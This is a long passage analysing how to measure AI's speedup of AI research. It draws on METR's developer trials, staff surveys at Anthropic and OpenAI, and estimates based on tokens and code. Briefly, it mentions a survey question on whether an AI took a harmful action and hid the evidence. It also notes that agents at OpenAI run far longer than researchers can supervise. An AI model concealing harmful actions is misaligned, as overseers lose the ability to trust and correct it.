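Both intervals include zero effect. Based on conversations with participants, METR (2026) believes the speedup had grown since the first trial, but it calls the new trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

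Uplift appears to have risen from 0.84x for everyone in the first trial to 1.22x for the ten who came back, an improvement by a factor of 1.45. If the two trials are independent, the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 1.05 to 2, so the improvement is probably not just luck, but it could be anything from trivial to a doubling. The ten who returned may also have differed from the six who did not. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would not fix the problem of missing people and tasks, which METR considers more serious.

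### Which way each failure pushes the result

More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. The trial therefore lacks many of the people who expect the most from AI. The first trial showed that high expectations don't prove a large uplift, but people who have organized their work around agents probably do gain more than others, so their absence probably makes the estimate too low. METR attributes the developers' reluctance mainly to their rising expectations of AI and thinks its pay cut contributed. It can't separate the two effects because the tools improved during the same period that it cut pay.

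Among developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Withholding these tasks also makes the estimate too low, and the bias could be large because developers in the first trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks AI would help with most.

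Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. People are most likely to give up when a task turns out to be harder than they expected. If that happened here, the no-AI tasks left in the data are the easier ones, and uplift again looks too small. Correcting for the developers' forecasts doesn't help, because they made those forecasts before they discovered the extra difficulty. An evaluator can reduce this bias by recording the hours spent on each abandoned task and treating them as the minimum time the task would have taken, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends.

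Differences in quality could bias the result in either direction. Some developers said that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. A comparison of hours leaves out both the value of useful tests that AI may lead people to add and the time someone may later spend fixing untidy code it leaves behind. Reviewers who don't know which condition produced the code could settle the question by scoring it.

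Timing became harder because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, waits 40 minutes and spends 10 minutes checking the result. Recording the full hour gives no uplift, while recording only the 20 active minutes gives an uplift of 3x. If the developer did useful work during the wait, 3x is closer to the truth, but it is still too high if they lost time switching between tasks.

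Another problem probably pushes the estimate up. Some developers said that with agents they attempted different types of task, ones that suit AI. Any such tasks they submitted move the estimate towards uplift on new tasks, which is usually higher. METR judges all of these problems less severe than the missing people and tasks, and concludes that its estimate is likely to be a lower bound. That seems right, but it isn't certain because some of the biases point the other way.

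### How much the withheld tasks could hide

Suppose that before AI, developers spent 40 of every 100 hours on tasks that AI now makes three times as fast, and 60 hours on tasks where uplift is only 1.05x. If they withhold all the tasks in the first group from the trial, the trial measures an uplift of 1.05x. But AI cuts the 40 hours to 13.3 and the 60 hours to 57.1. The same work now takes 70.5 hours, so uplift on the pre-AI mix of tasks is 100 ÷ 70.5, or about 1.42x.

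In general, if developers withhold tasks that made up a share w of their pre-AI time, then

uplift on old tasks = 1 ÷ (w/s + (1 − w)/u)

where s is the uplift on the withheld tasks and u is the uplift the trial finds on the rest. With u at 1.05x:

| Share of pre-AI time withheld | If AI makes withheld tasks 3x as fast | If 10x as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12x | 1.15x | 1.17x |
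| 20% | 1.21x | 1.28x | 1.31x |
| 40% | 1.42x | 1.64x | 1.75x |

The upper limit is the uplift if AI did the withheld tasks instantly. It equals u ÷ (1 − w), where w is the share of work withheld, so an evaluator can calculate it without knowing how much AI helps with the withheld tasks. METR's survey gives the share of developers who withheld something, not the share of work they withheld, so nobody can calculate the limit for this trial. Future evaluators could ask participants to write down each task they hold back and roughly how long it would take without AI. Writing this down takes a minute or two per task.

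They would also have to ask whether the participant would have done the task at all before AI. The developer who dreaded spending 20 hours on a task that takes two hours with AI might have left it undone. Such a task isn't part of the mix of tasks people did before AI, and uplift on new tasks has no comparable upper limit.

### Looking for the missing uplift in the data

METR published its data, so outsiders can check whether AI helped some developers or tasks much more than others. A reanalysis found that tasks took about 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer with the highest estimated benefit, the saving was 25%.

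The same analysis then assumed that the data were missing half of all tasks and half of all developers, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest observed time savings. This raised the overall time saving to about 20%, an uplift of 1.25x.

These figures are a rough guide at best. The analysis gave no margins of error, and its one-hour cutoff was chosen from several partly because it showed a larger difference. Forecasts of minutes saved are also poor at identifying tasks with high uplift, because saving an hour on a 20-hour task saves only 5%. Most importantly, nobody can infer the uplift on withheld tasks from the tasks developers submitted. A task that falls from 20 hours to two takes 90% less time, a far larger saving than any average in these data. The 1.25x figure shows that moderate selection could hide a moderate uplift, but it doesn't limit how much uplift stronger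 selection could hide.

### What the repairs cost

The costs below are for distinguishing a 1.5x uplift from a 2x uplift, which takes about 150 tasks if completion times vary as they did in METR's first trial. They cover only participants' pay, at $150 an hour except where the design requires higher pay.

| Design | Rough cost | Bias removed or reduced | Bias added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial at $300 an hour | $90,000 for 150 two-hour tasks | Refusals and withheld tasks | People postpone tasks until the trial ends |
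| Randomizing people | $108,000 for 360 two-hour tasks | Withholding to avoid an unlucky draw | People assigned to work without AI drop out |
| Fixed task | $180,000 for 150 eight-hour sessions | All choice of tasks by participants | Unfamiliar, easily scored work flatters AI |
| Fixed task with an added AI-only group | About $20,000 more for 75 runs | Crediting the person with what AI does alone | Results depend on how people may work with the AI |

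The figure for randomizing people assumes 15 tasks per person and the same modest differences between people that raised the first trial's requirement 2.4-fold. The AI-only figure uses $282, the average price of a model's run in TasteVal.

### Paying more and asking for less

METR suggests that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would get more people to comply. For a company testing its own researchers, the lost work outweighs the pay. If AI doubles a researcher's output, spending half of a week without it loses a quarter of that week's work. The company therefore loses more work as uplift grows, which is also when it most needs the measurement.

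The shorter the trial, the more easily a participant can put off a task until the trial ends. To prevent this, the evaluator could draw tasks at random from the team's existing backlog instead of letting participants submit them. Some participants would still refuse or abandon tasks, but the evaluator would know which tasks those were.

Another option is to forbid AI on a smaller share of tasks. A trial with 240 tasks split evenly has 120 without AI. If the evaluator randomly forbids AI on only one task in five, the same precision takes 375 tasks, but only 75 of them are without AI. Developers who won't give up AI for half their tasks may agree to give it up for a fifth. The extra 135 tasks add fairly little work if people would have done them with AI anyway and the evaluator only has to time them.

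### Randomizing people

If each developer is assigned to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them, nobody has a reason to keep particular tasks out of the trial. However, METR expects this design to worsen selection bias in who takes part. Developers who object to doing half their work without AI will object more to doing all of it that way.

Dropout biases the results most when it differs between the groups. If the people who rely most on AI leave the no-AI group, those who remain work well without it, so the estimated uplift is too low. Evaluators should report how many people left each group, because a large difference can undo the benefit of randomizing.

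Participants also have to commit to their tasks before they learn which group they are in. Otherwise, those with AI will move to new tasks while those without it stay with old ones, and comparing hours per task becomes meaningless. An evaluator who can value the finished work could instead let both groups choose their tasks freely and compare the value of what each produced. That would come closer to measuring uplift in value than any other trial design here, but research output is hard to value over a few weeks.

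### Giving everyone the same task

With a fixed task, participants can't withhold work or change its scope, and the evaluator can score every result the same way. People still have to agree to work without AI, but one day without it is much easier to accept than months.

The main drawback is that the participants don't know the code. In METR's first trial, AI was least useful on work that developers already knew well, so a task that is new to everyone probably overstates the uplift in a researcher's own project. Choosing a task that a program can score also inflates the measured uplift. Using two tasks would at least reduce the effect of differences between people. Half the participants would do task A with AI and task B without it, and the other half would do the reverse.

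The newest trial avoids refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

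This is closer to AI research than METR's earlier trials, and counting only active time avoids the confusion over waiting. But the 1.8x is uplift over an earlier model, Opus 4.6. To convert it to uplift over working without AI, an evaluator would still need to know how much Opus 4.6 itself sped people up, either from a trial with a no-AI group or from older records of people working unaided.

The 1.8x figure may also be higher than the uplift on most research, because models already do very well alone at making scripts faster, and because diminishing returns can inflate time savings, as they probably did in TasteVal. Repeating the trial with several tasks, including one that requires choosing a research question, would show how much the figure depends on this task. The evaluator should also report how much computation each group used, because a model that does more work between instructions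 can save active human time by using a lot of computation.

*AI and the future of work* describes a pilot that the UK's AI Security Institute designed to study productivity in common workplace tasks, using a representative sample of the country's workforce. Such a sample reduces the risk of recruiting unusual volunteers, but office tasks are a poor guide to how AI affects researchers' work.

### People alone, AI alone, and both together

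Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same research tasks, and reporting each group's performance and the gaps between groups. Most of the cost comes from recruiting experts and designing rules for how they work with the AI. Adding the AI-only runs costs very little when a human baseline already exists.

The third group can show that a two-group trial understates uplift. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours alone and five hours with AI, so uplift is 4x. If AI alone succeeds in 60% of its attempts, a researcher could let it try first, spend half an hour checking the result, and do the task with AI only if the attempt failed. The average time would then be 0.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.5 hours, an uplift of 8x. The two-group trial would miss this additional speedup because it requires a person to take part from the start. The calculation assumes that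 the check catches every failure, so a trial should also measure how many failures it catches.

AI-only runs are easy to repeat. Anthropic timed Claude Opus 4.7 three times on each task in a set and found that its times varied little, though one attempt at detecting a beach ball took much longer, probably because the model chose an outdated algorithm. These times cover only the steps that the model finished, so a model that fails quickly at everything difficult would look fast. Evaluators therefore need to report the model's success rate as well.

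If people with AI do better than AI alone, the explanation depends on how the trial's rules let them work together. Chan and colleagues point out that if the person mostly supervises, the gap suggests that human oversight still improves the work. If the person and the AI do separate parts without interacting, the gap is not evidence about oversight. The result also depends on the tasks, since ambiguous, long projects favor collaboration and well-defined work that agents can split up favors AI alone. A developer could therefore get either result by choosing its tasks, and Chan and colleagues note that a large advantage for people with AI could undermine the marketing of agents. Outsiders should ask to see the task list before they see the results.

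### When people have lost practice

Every design with a no-AI group also assumes that people can still work as they did before AI. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post about testing people and AI together, argues that this is no longer true of most software engineers. In its example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes an engineer 20 hours without AI. If the same engineer needs five hours with AI, a new trial would find an uplift of 4x, but the uplift over the 2024 time is only 1.6x. This bias raises the measured uplift, while missing people and tasks lower it, and it could eventually outweigh their effect.

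The 1.6x is the relevant figure for judging whether AI has accelerated research, because it compares the engineer's speed now with the speed of the same work before AI existed. The 4x is how much the engineer would slow down if they lost AI tomorrow. The post doesn't measure the loss of skill, but an evaluator could estimate it by giving people tasks for which there are older completion times without AI. A few days of practice without AI before the trial might also restore some of the lost speed.

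### Trials of whole teams

Research groups share code, data and conclusions, so one person's faster work can create more work for colleagues. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session in which 12 researchers carried out tasks with AI. The session had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether its problems came from AI, time pressure or unclear roles, and nobody independently scored the results. The paper is most useful for its list of what to measure next time, including the hours a team spends communicating, combining its members' work and verifying it. METR's first trial timed the developers who wrote the code but not the colleagues who reviewed it. A trial of a research team designed the same way would miss any extra time reviewers spent.

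## Asking research staff how much AI helps them

A survey can reach people who refuse to join a trial and cover the tasks they would hold back from one. In February 2026 METR listed questionnaires among the methods it would try next, although people's reports of their own productivity are hard to interpret. Respondents have to estimate how productive they would have been without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. A survey therefore measures how much staff believe AI helps them. Careful design can make those beliefs more specific and better considered, but can't guarantee that they are true.

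Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question.

### Wording the question

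METR asked one question about speed and three about value:

| What respondents estimated | Answer that means 2x | Kind of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How long the tasks they did with AI would have taken without it | Twice as long | Speed, close to uplift on new tasks |
| How many months they would need without AI to match the value of last month's work | Two months | Value, in working time |
| How many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them | Two copies | Value, in numbers of people |
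| What fraction of the value they would have produced without AI | Half | Value, as a share |

METR prefers the value questions because they come closer to measuring what a person contributes to AI progress, though it concedes that value is harder to think about. Cadillac tasks can greatly inflate answers to the speed question. Someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand can truthfully report a speed of 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9x, even if nobody needed the website. METR had expected such cases to produce a larger gap between speed and value than it found.

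Answers to the three value questions were also inconsistent. METR had designed the question about fractions so that an answer of a half would roughly match an answer of two months, but the answers differed meaningfully. It had also expected people to name more copies than months, since extra people are less useful than extra speed, but the answers did not clearly show this. Respondents probably did not distinguish these ideas as sharply as METR did. It is worth asking at least two value questions, because an evaluator who asks only one cannot detect this inconsistency.

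The answer options also matter. Anthropic's August 2025 questionnaire offered bands 20 percentage points wide, with a top band for anyone who got over 100% more done. Anthropic reported an average gain of 50%, with 14% of respondents in the top band. Any average calculated from these bands depends on the value assigned to the top one. Counting it as 300% instead of 150% would raise the average by 21 percentage points. Asking respondents for a number avoids this problem. Anthropic also asked how AI affected time and output on each type of task, but only in terms such as "slight decrease", which can't be converted into a factor.

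Surveys may need to define even phrases that seem clear. More than half of Anthropic's respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, but Anthropic noted that some may have taken the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, while others may have included work that needs light oversight.

### Questions that suggest an answer

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and later shared the questions with METR. The survey's title referred to "ASL 4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy that would have required stronger safeguards, and its first line told staff that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The most important question was in a table of capabilities that Anthropic did not "expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic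 Risk Report* called it plausible that this framing led employees to understate what the model could do.

That question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would have given the same answers whether they all put the chance at 1% or at 49%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

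Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent messages to those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had wrongly counted this as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of them. It would be fairer to question a random selection of respondents, whatever they answered, and to publish both their first and final answers.

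A productivity question can also bias answers toward reporting a gain. Anthropic's August 2025 questionnaire had six bands for getting more done and only one for getting less done. It also asked staff for their names before asking them to tell their employer how useful they found its product. Anonymous answers would be more candid, but the company could not match them with work records. An outside organization could hold the names and do the matching.

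### Whom to ask

METR recruited respondents through the code-hosting site GitHub, academic directories, its staff's contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR suspects that people who start and finish such a survey have thought unusually hard about AI or hold unusual views on it.

A low response rate can greatly skew the result. Imagine that 60% of the people invited would answer 1.5x and 40% would answer 3x. If the second group is three times as likely to reply, it makes up two-thirds of the respondents, and the median rises from 1.5x to 3x. Inviting ten times as many people would not correct this. A company has a complete list of its staff, so it can draw a random sample and report how many people replied. It can also give them working time to answer.

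METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group it examined. They may have corrected for their organization's finding that people overestimate their gains from AI, or overcorrected for it. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to move to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. An evaluator could test how much knowing about the finding matters by describing the trial's result to a random half of respondents before they answer. If that half gave much lower estimates, neither half's estimates would deserve much confidence.

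METR recommends that companies tracking the acceleration of AI research ask managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees produce, rather than asking the employees themselves. A manager can often tell whether a project needed the extra dashboards, and has less reason to mistake a pleasant way of working for a productive one. But managers don't see how long tasks take, and those who approved the spending on AI may want it to look worthwhile. METR has not yet tested its recommendation. Expertise alone is not enough, since the economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial were further off than the developers in it. It would be safest for an evaluator to ask staff about time and managers about value, for the same projects, and to look into any disagreements.

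### Checking the answers

METR gave each respondent points for answers that looked careless or contradictory. Respondents got three points for reporting more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, because agents are built on language models. They also got three points for reporting a clear gain on one measure and a clear loss on another, and one point if their shares of working time added up to 150% or more. METR removed the 10 of 359 people who had more than five points.

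About 3% of the answers were bad enough to discard, but only about a third of respondents had no points. Some points are trivial, such as those for skipping a question. Still, many people gave at least one answer that didn't fit with their others, and METR found that the median for speed could change depending on how strict the filter was.

METR also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median respondent would give up 29% of that month's salary, which seems broadly consistent with a large gain. METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated salary. Employers also receive most of the benefit when staff produce more, so an employee's offer is a poor measure of what the tools are worth to the company. METR suggests asking employers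 instead, and actually removing some people's access for a month so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully.

The most revealing check was to look at the work itself. Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR reviewed each case:

- Two had public output that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the change in value.
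- Two described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.
- Two had given too little information to judge.

METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven. The group was small and deliberately chosen to be extreme, so this result doesn't show that ordinary answers are inflated too. An evaluator could examine a random sample of respondents in the same way, and inside a company could inspect most of their work.

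Respondents can agree with each other and still all make the same error. They recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, which is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time. That trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, but the similar figures suggest that another year of experience had not led people to lower their estimates of the earlier uplift.

### Anthropic's figures, from 1.5x to 4x

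| Model or date | People surveyed | Reported gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | Average of 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Mean of 2.52x, median of 2x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 | Geometric mean of about 4x |

This table doesn't reliably show a trend, because the people surveyed, the questions and the type of average all changed. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Leaving out the one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%.

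The figure for Mythos Preview came from a poll on the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic used the geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root, so that extreme answers count for less. For example, answers of 1x, 2x and 32x have an ordinary mean of 11.7x but a geometric mean of 4x. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so if both figures used the same kind of mean, the rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would be at least as large as the table suggests. The change of respondents could still explain part of the rise.

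Staff averages also differ greatly from at least one estimate for the company as a whole. In February 2026, around the time of the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%. Both figures could be honest, because employees tend to think of the tasks a new model has just made faster, while the company's speed also depends on work AI has not yet sped up.

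### The dispute over the 4x figure

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had not defined "productivity uplift" or published the question, and that outsiders could not tell how long people had spent answering. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model, but Greenblatt could not tell whether the company believed the 4x figure. The missing details mattered more than usual because Anthropic had not released the model, so outsiders had almost no other direct evidence of its effect on research.

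Greenblatt's guess is about 1.55x for serial labor acceleration, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It is based on using AI models, talking to Anthropic employees and an impression that those who had thought carefully about the question would choose something closer to 1.5x than 4x. Outsiders can't check those conversations, so the guess is no better documented than the poll. Its advantage is that the quantity being estimated is clearly defined. Greenblatt also disputed how much uplift it would take to double the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as staff.

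Anthropic soon answered part of the criticism by publishing more details about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed them. In June, Anthropic also explained which projects the question covered.

METR's survey offers a rough way to reconcile the two numbers. Its respondents reported a median of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, as METR suspects, and the same relationship held on a logarithmic scale, their 4x would correspond to between 1.5x and 2.4x in value. Greenblatt's guess is at the bottom of that range. The true figure could be even lower if METR's respondents overestimated value too. However, Kwa inferred an uplift of more than 2x at Anthropic from the amount of code its staff merged in the second quarter of 2026, though others at METR disagree. A figure between 1.5x and 2.5x therefore seems more plausible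 than 4x for the models of last spring, though the evidence is limited.

Anthropic's later statements rely less on staff averages, as in the single sentence about research speed in its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic publicly described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold, while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Readers would have learned far more from the estimate and its range.

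Greenblatt had also wanted a third party to survey or interview AI companies' staff. METR did some of this between August and October. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has little of the material needed to check METR's judgment.

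A developer could answer most of these objections without revealing any research secrets. It would need to publish:

- the exact question, the answer options and any introduction that staff read
- how it chose people, how many it invited and how many answered
- how long respondents had used the model, and how long they spent on the survey
- the full distribution of answers, including any that changed after a follow-up
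- its own best estimate of the uplift, if that differs from the staff average

### What OpenAI's researchers report

For its November 2026 report, OpenAI asked respondents about a hypothetical trade instead of a multiplier. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

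If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, the team would need 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67, times as many people to do the same work without AI. This is the team's parallel labor acceleration, and it falls within the range of METR's value medians. The serial figure would be lower, at about 1.3x for a team that becomes only 1.41 times as fast when it doubles in size.

A trade is easier to picture than a multiplier, and it makes people consider what the team would lose. But people may dislike giving up colleagues even hypothetically, which would make the figure too low. A three-month period may raise it, because a team can manage for a while without the people who plan its next projects or train its new members.

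OpenAI's interviews also covered AI's judgment and ideas, which a speedup multiplier doesn't measure. Researchers criticized the agents' judgment about research and complained of "AI slop", meaning plentiful but poor output. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are selected recollections from a company reporting on its own product, but they suggest that AI has begun to help decide what to try, the stage of research for which tests provide the least evidence.

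### What a trial can't find out

A trial needs tasks that start and finish within days. Staff can also describe work that doesn't fit in a trial, such as planning a year of experiments or abandoning a weak idea, and explain where AI gets in the way. METR asked in its survey how people review AI-written work, and whether an AI had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence. A trial with a few dozen participants would probably be too small to find such incidents.

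Surveys can also cover kinds of uplift that nobody can create in an experiment, such as serial labor acceleration, and models that only employees may use. They also cost less per person. METR paid about 70% of its 349 survey respondents an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total, compared with about $74,000 for the working time of the 16 developers in its first trial. A company surveying its own staff would take up only their time.

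Asking the same people the same questions each year would make the answers more useful, because consistent overestimation distorts the change between years less than it distorts each year's estimate. METR hopes to do this. Its respondents estimated their uplift at 2x in March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027, so a second survey could compare that prediction with what they report then. Checking whether either number is accurate will still require evidence that doesn't come from the respondents. Companies already collect a lot of this evidence in their records of code, computing and experiments.

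## Estimating uplift from usage, code and experiment records

Telemetry, the records that tools produce automatically, covers everyone who uses a company's systems and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it can't show what people would have done without AI, so an evaluator has to assume something, for example that a line of code is worth as much now as it was in 2024.

These assumptions are easier to defend when the record reflects the value of research more directly. Tokens and spending reflect it least directly. The hours that agents run, the code that staff merge and the experiments they carry out are in between. Researchers' own use of time reflects it most directly, because people tend to spend their hours on the work they think is most worth doing.

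### Tokens and spending

The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to Johnston, Holtz and colleagues in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many as in November.

OpenAI also puts a dollar value on its researchers' use of agents, using the prices it charges outside customers. Tunguz, an investor, read the March figure in the table off OpenAI's chart, and the highest November figure comes from Udinmwen.

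| Date | Median researcher, per day | Heavy users, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2026 | about $14 | not given |
| Mid-August 2026 | over $600 | over $7,000 (90th percentile) |
| November 2026 report | $2,400 | up to $23,000 |

According to Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, this spending had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, any uplift estimate quickly goes out of date. For example, a survey of OpenAI's researchers in March would have covered people who typically used $14 of AI a day.

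Spending and token use are poor measures of uplift. Median spending rose about 43-fold between late March and mid-August, and nobody suggests that research output grew by a similar factor. Spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, and token use rises when a model reasons for longer about the same problem. A more efficient model could reduce both while helping people more.

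Spending on agents would be better evidence of their value if researchers had to give something up for it. At list prices, $2,400 a day is about $600,000 over 250 working days, which would be a strong sign of value if a team had chosen it over hiring another person. But OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, and a researcher who starts another agent doesn't pay for it. A company could learn more by giving each team a single budget to divide between agents, computing power and staff.

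### Agent working time

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human work, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. This total counts agents that run at the same time separately, including those that other agents start. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked.

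How much human work an hour of agent time replaces depends on how fast the agents work and how much of their work researchers use. If agents work at the same speed as people and researchers use the results of a tenth of their running time, the 24.8 hours replace about 2.5 hours of human work. If agents are four times as fast and researchers use 40% of what they do, the same 24.8 hours replace about 40 hours of human work. A faster model could lower the 3.1 figure, because it would finish the same work sooner.

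The figure is more useful for judging oversight. Even if OpenAI's researchers did nothing but supervise agents, they would have only about 19 minutes for each hour of agent runtime. So they must leave much of the agents' activity unread or rely on other software to check it.

### Code per contributor

OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were contributing code faster, but cautioned that the relationship between code and research progress is uncertain. In November, it listed lines of code changed as one of its research outputs. That label overstates what the measure shows, because code is only one of the inputs to research.

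Anthropic's figure has had more scrutiny. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. METR (2026) cited the eightfold rise as an example of evidence that is hard to translate into research productivity.

The figure is an average, so a few very heavy users could account for much of the rise. The group being averaged can also change, because Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed any code in the previous 12 months. If sales staff began writing small programs, they would probably lower the average, while the departure of people who rarely wrote code would raise it. Kwa thinks neither effect is likely to be large.

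### From eight times the code to 2.83x

In July 2026 Kwa, who works at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate what the eightfold rise implies for uplift. The model divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

uplift = C^β × N^(1 − β)

C is a researcher's code output as a multiple of what it was before AI, and N is the corresponding multiple for everything else they produce. β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. If a researcher produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, uplift is 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or 2.83x.

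This is an estimate of serial labor acceleration that counts only AI's speedup of coding. If AI also raised the output of other work by a factor of 1.3, uplift would be 3.22x.

### Why substitution barely matters

The simple model contains an assumption about how well code can substitute for other research work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is low when two kinds of work need each other, as a left shoe needs a right one, and high when more of one can make up for less of the other. The simple model sets σ at 1. Nobody knows the true value for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values that would all produce eight times the code:

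| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (simple model) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

A researcher who used to code for four hours of an eight-hour day might now produce eight times as much code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, the researcher soon has enough of it and cuts coding to about 1.4 hours, which leaves 2.6 more hours for other work. Each hour of coding must then yield about 23 times as much code as before. If code is a good substitute, the researcher codes for 6.6 hours, and each hour must yield only 4.8 times as much. Coding speeds up much more in the first case, but extra code adds less value, so the overall uplift is similar in both.

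The calculation works because total code output, unlike coding speed, already reflects how people have rearranged their time. If Kwa had known only that people wrote eight times as much code per hour, the same three values of σ would have given uplifts from 2.2x to 4.5x. Kwa therefore recommends that companies measure total code output if they can measure only one of the two.

The cancellation is also partly luck, because it is closest when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (e²), and Anthropic's 8-fold rise happens to be near that. If Anthropic's code per contributor doubled again to 16 times the old level, the range would widen to between 3.2x and 4.9x, so the method will become less reliable if the trend continues.

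If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double their time for everything else, so they could use at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore means that either the proportions are flexible or Anthropic's staff are merging a lot of code that their research doesn't need.

### What could bring the estimate below 2x

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. Kwa found that ten developers in METR's first trial wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 to adjust for this leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which gives an uplift of about 2.1x in the simple model. Using the ends of the interval gives 1.8x and 2.6x.

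Kwa calls the 1.83 figure sketchy. It comes from early-2025 models, and Becker and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference in code length when they analyzed the trial. The timing of Anthropic's increase suggests that wordiness explains only part of it. AI was already writing most of the company's code when the multiple stood at 2.5x, so the later growth to 8x can't come mainly from a switch to wordier AI-written code. That argument is reasonable, but Kwa acknowledges that people may stop reading the code as agents get faster, which could make it more bloated.

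The extra code may also be less valuable, because much of it could come from Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. The simple model already allows for some decline in value as people write more code, so this objection holds only if the decline is larger than the model assumes. Kwa estimates that uplift would fall below 2x for this reason only if AI gave speedups of more than 20x on code worth just 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

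Kwa also tried a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code much less than routine code. This version gives an uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x before correcting for wordiness, and 1.84x to 2.08x after.

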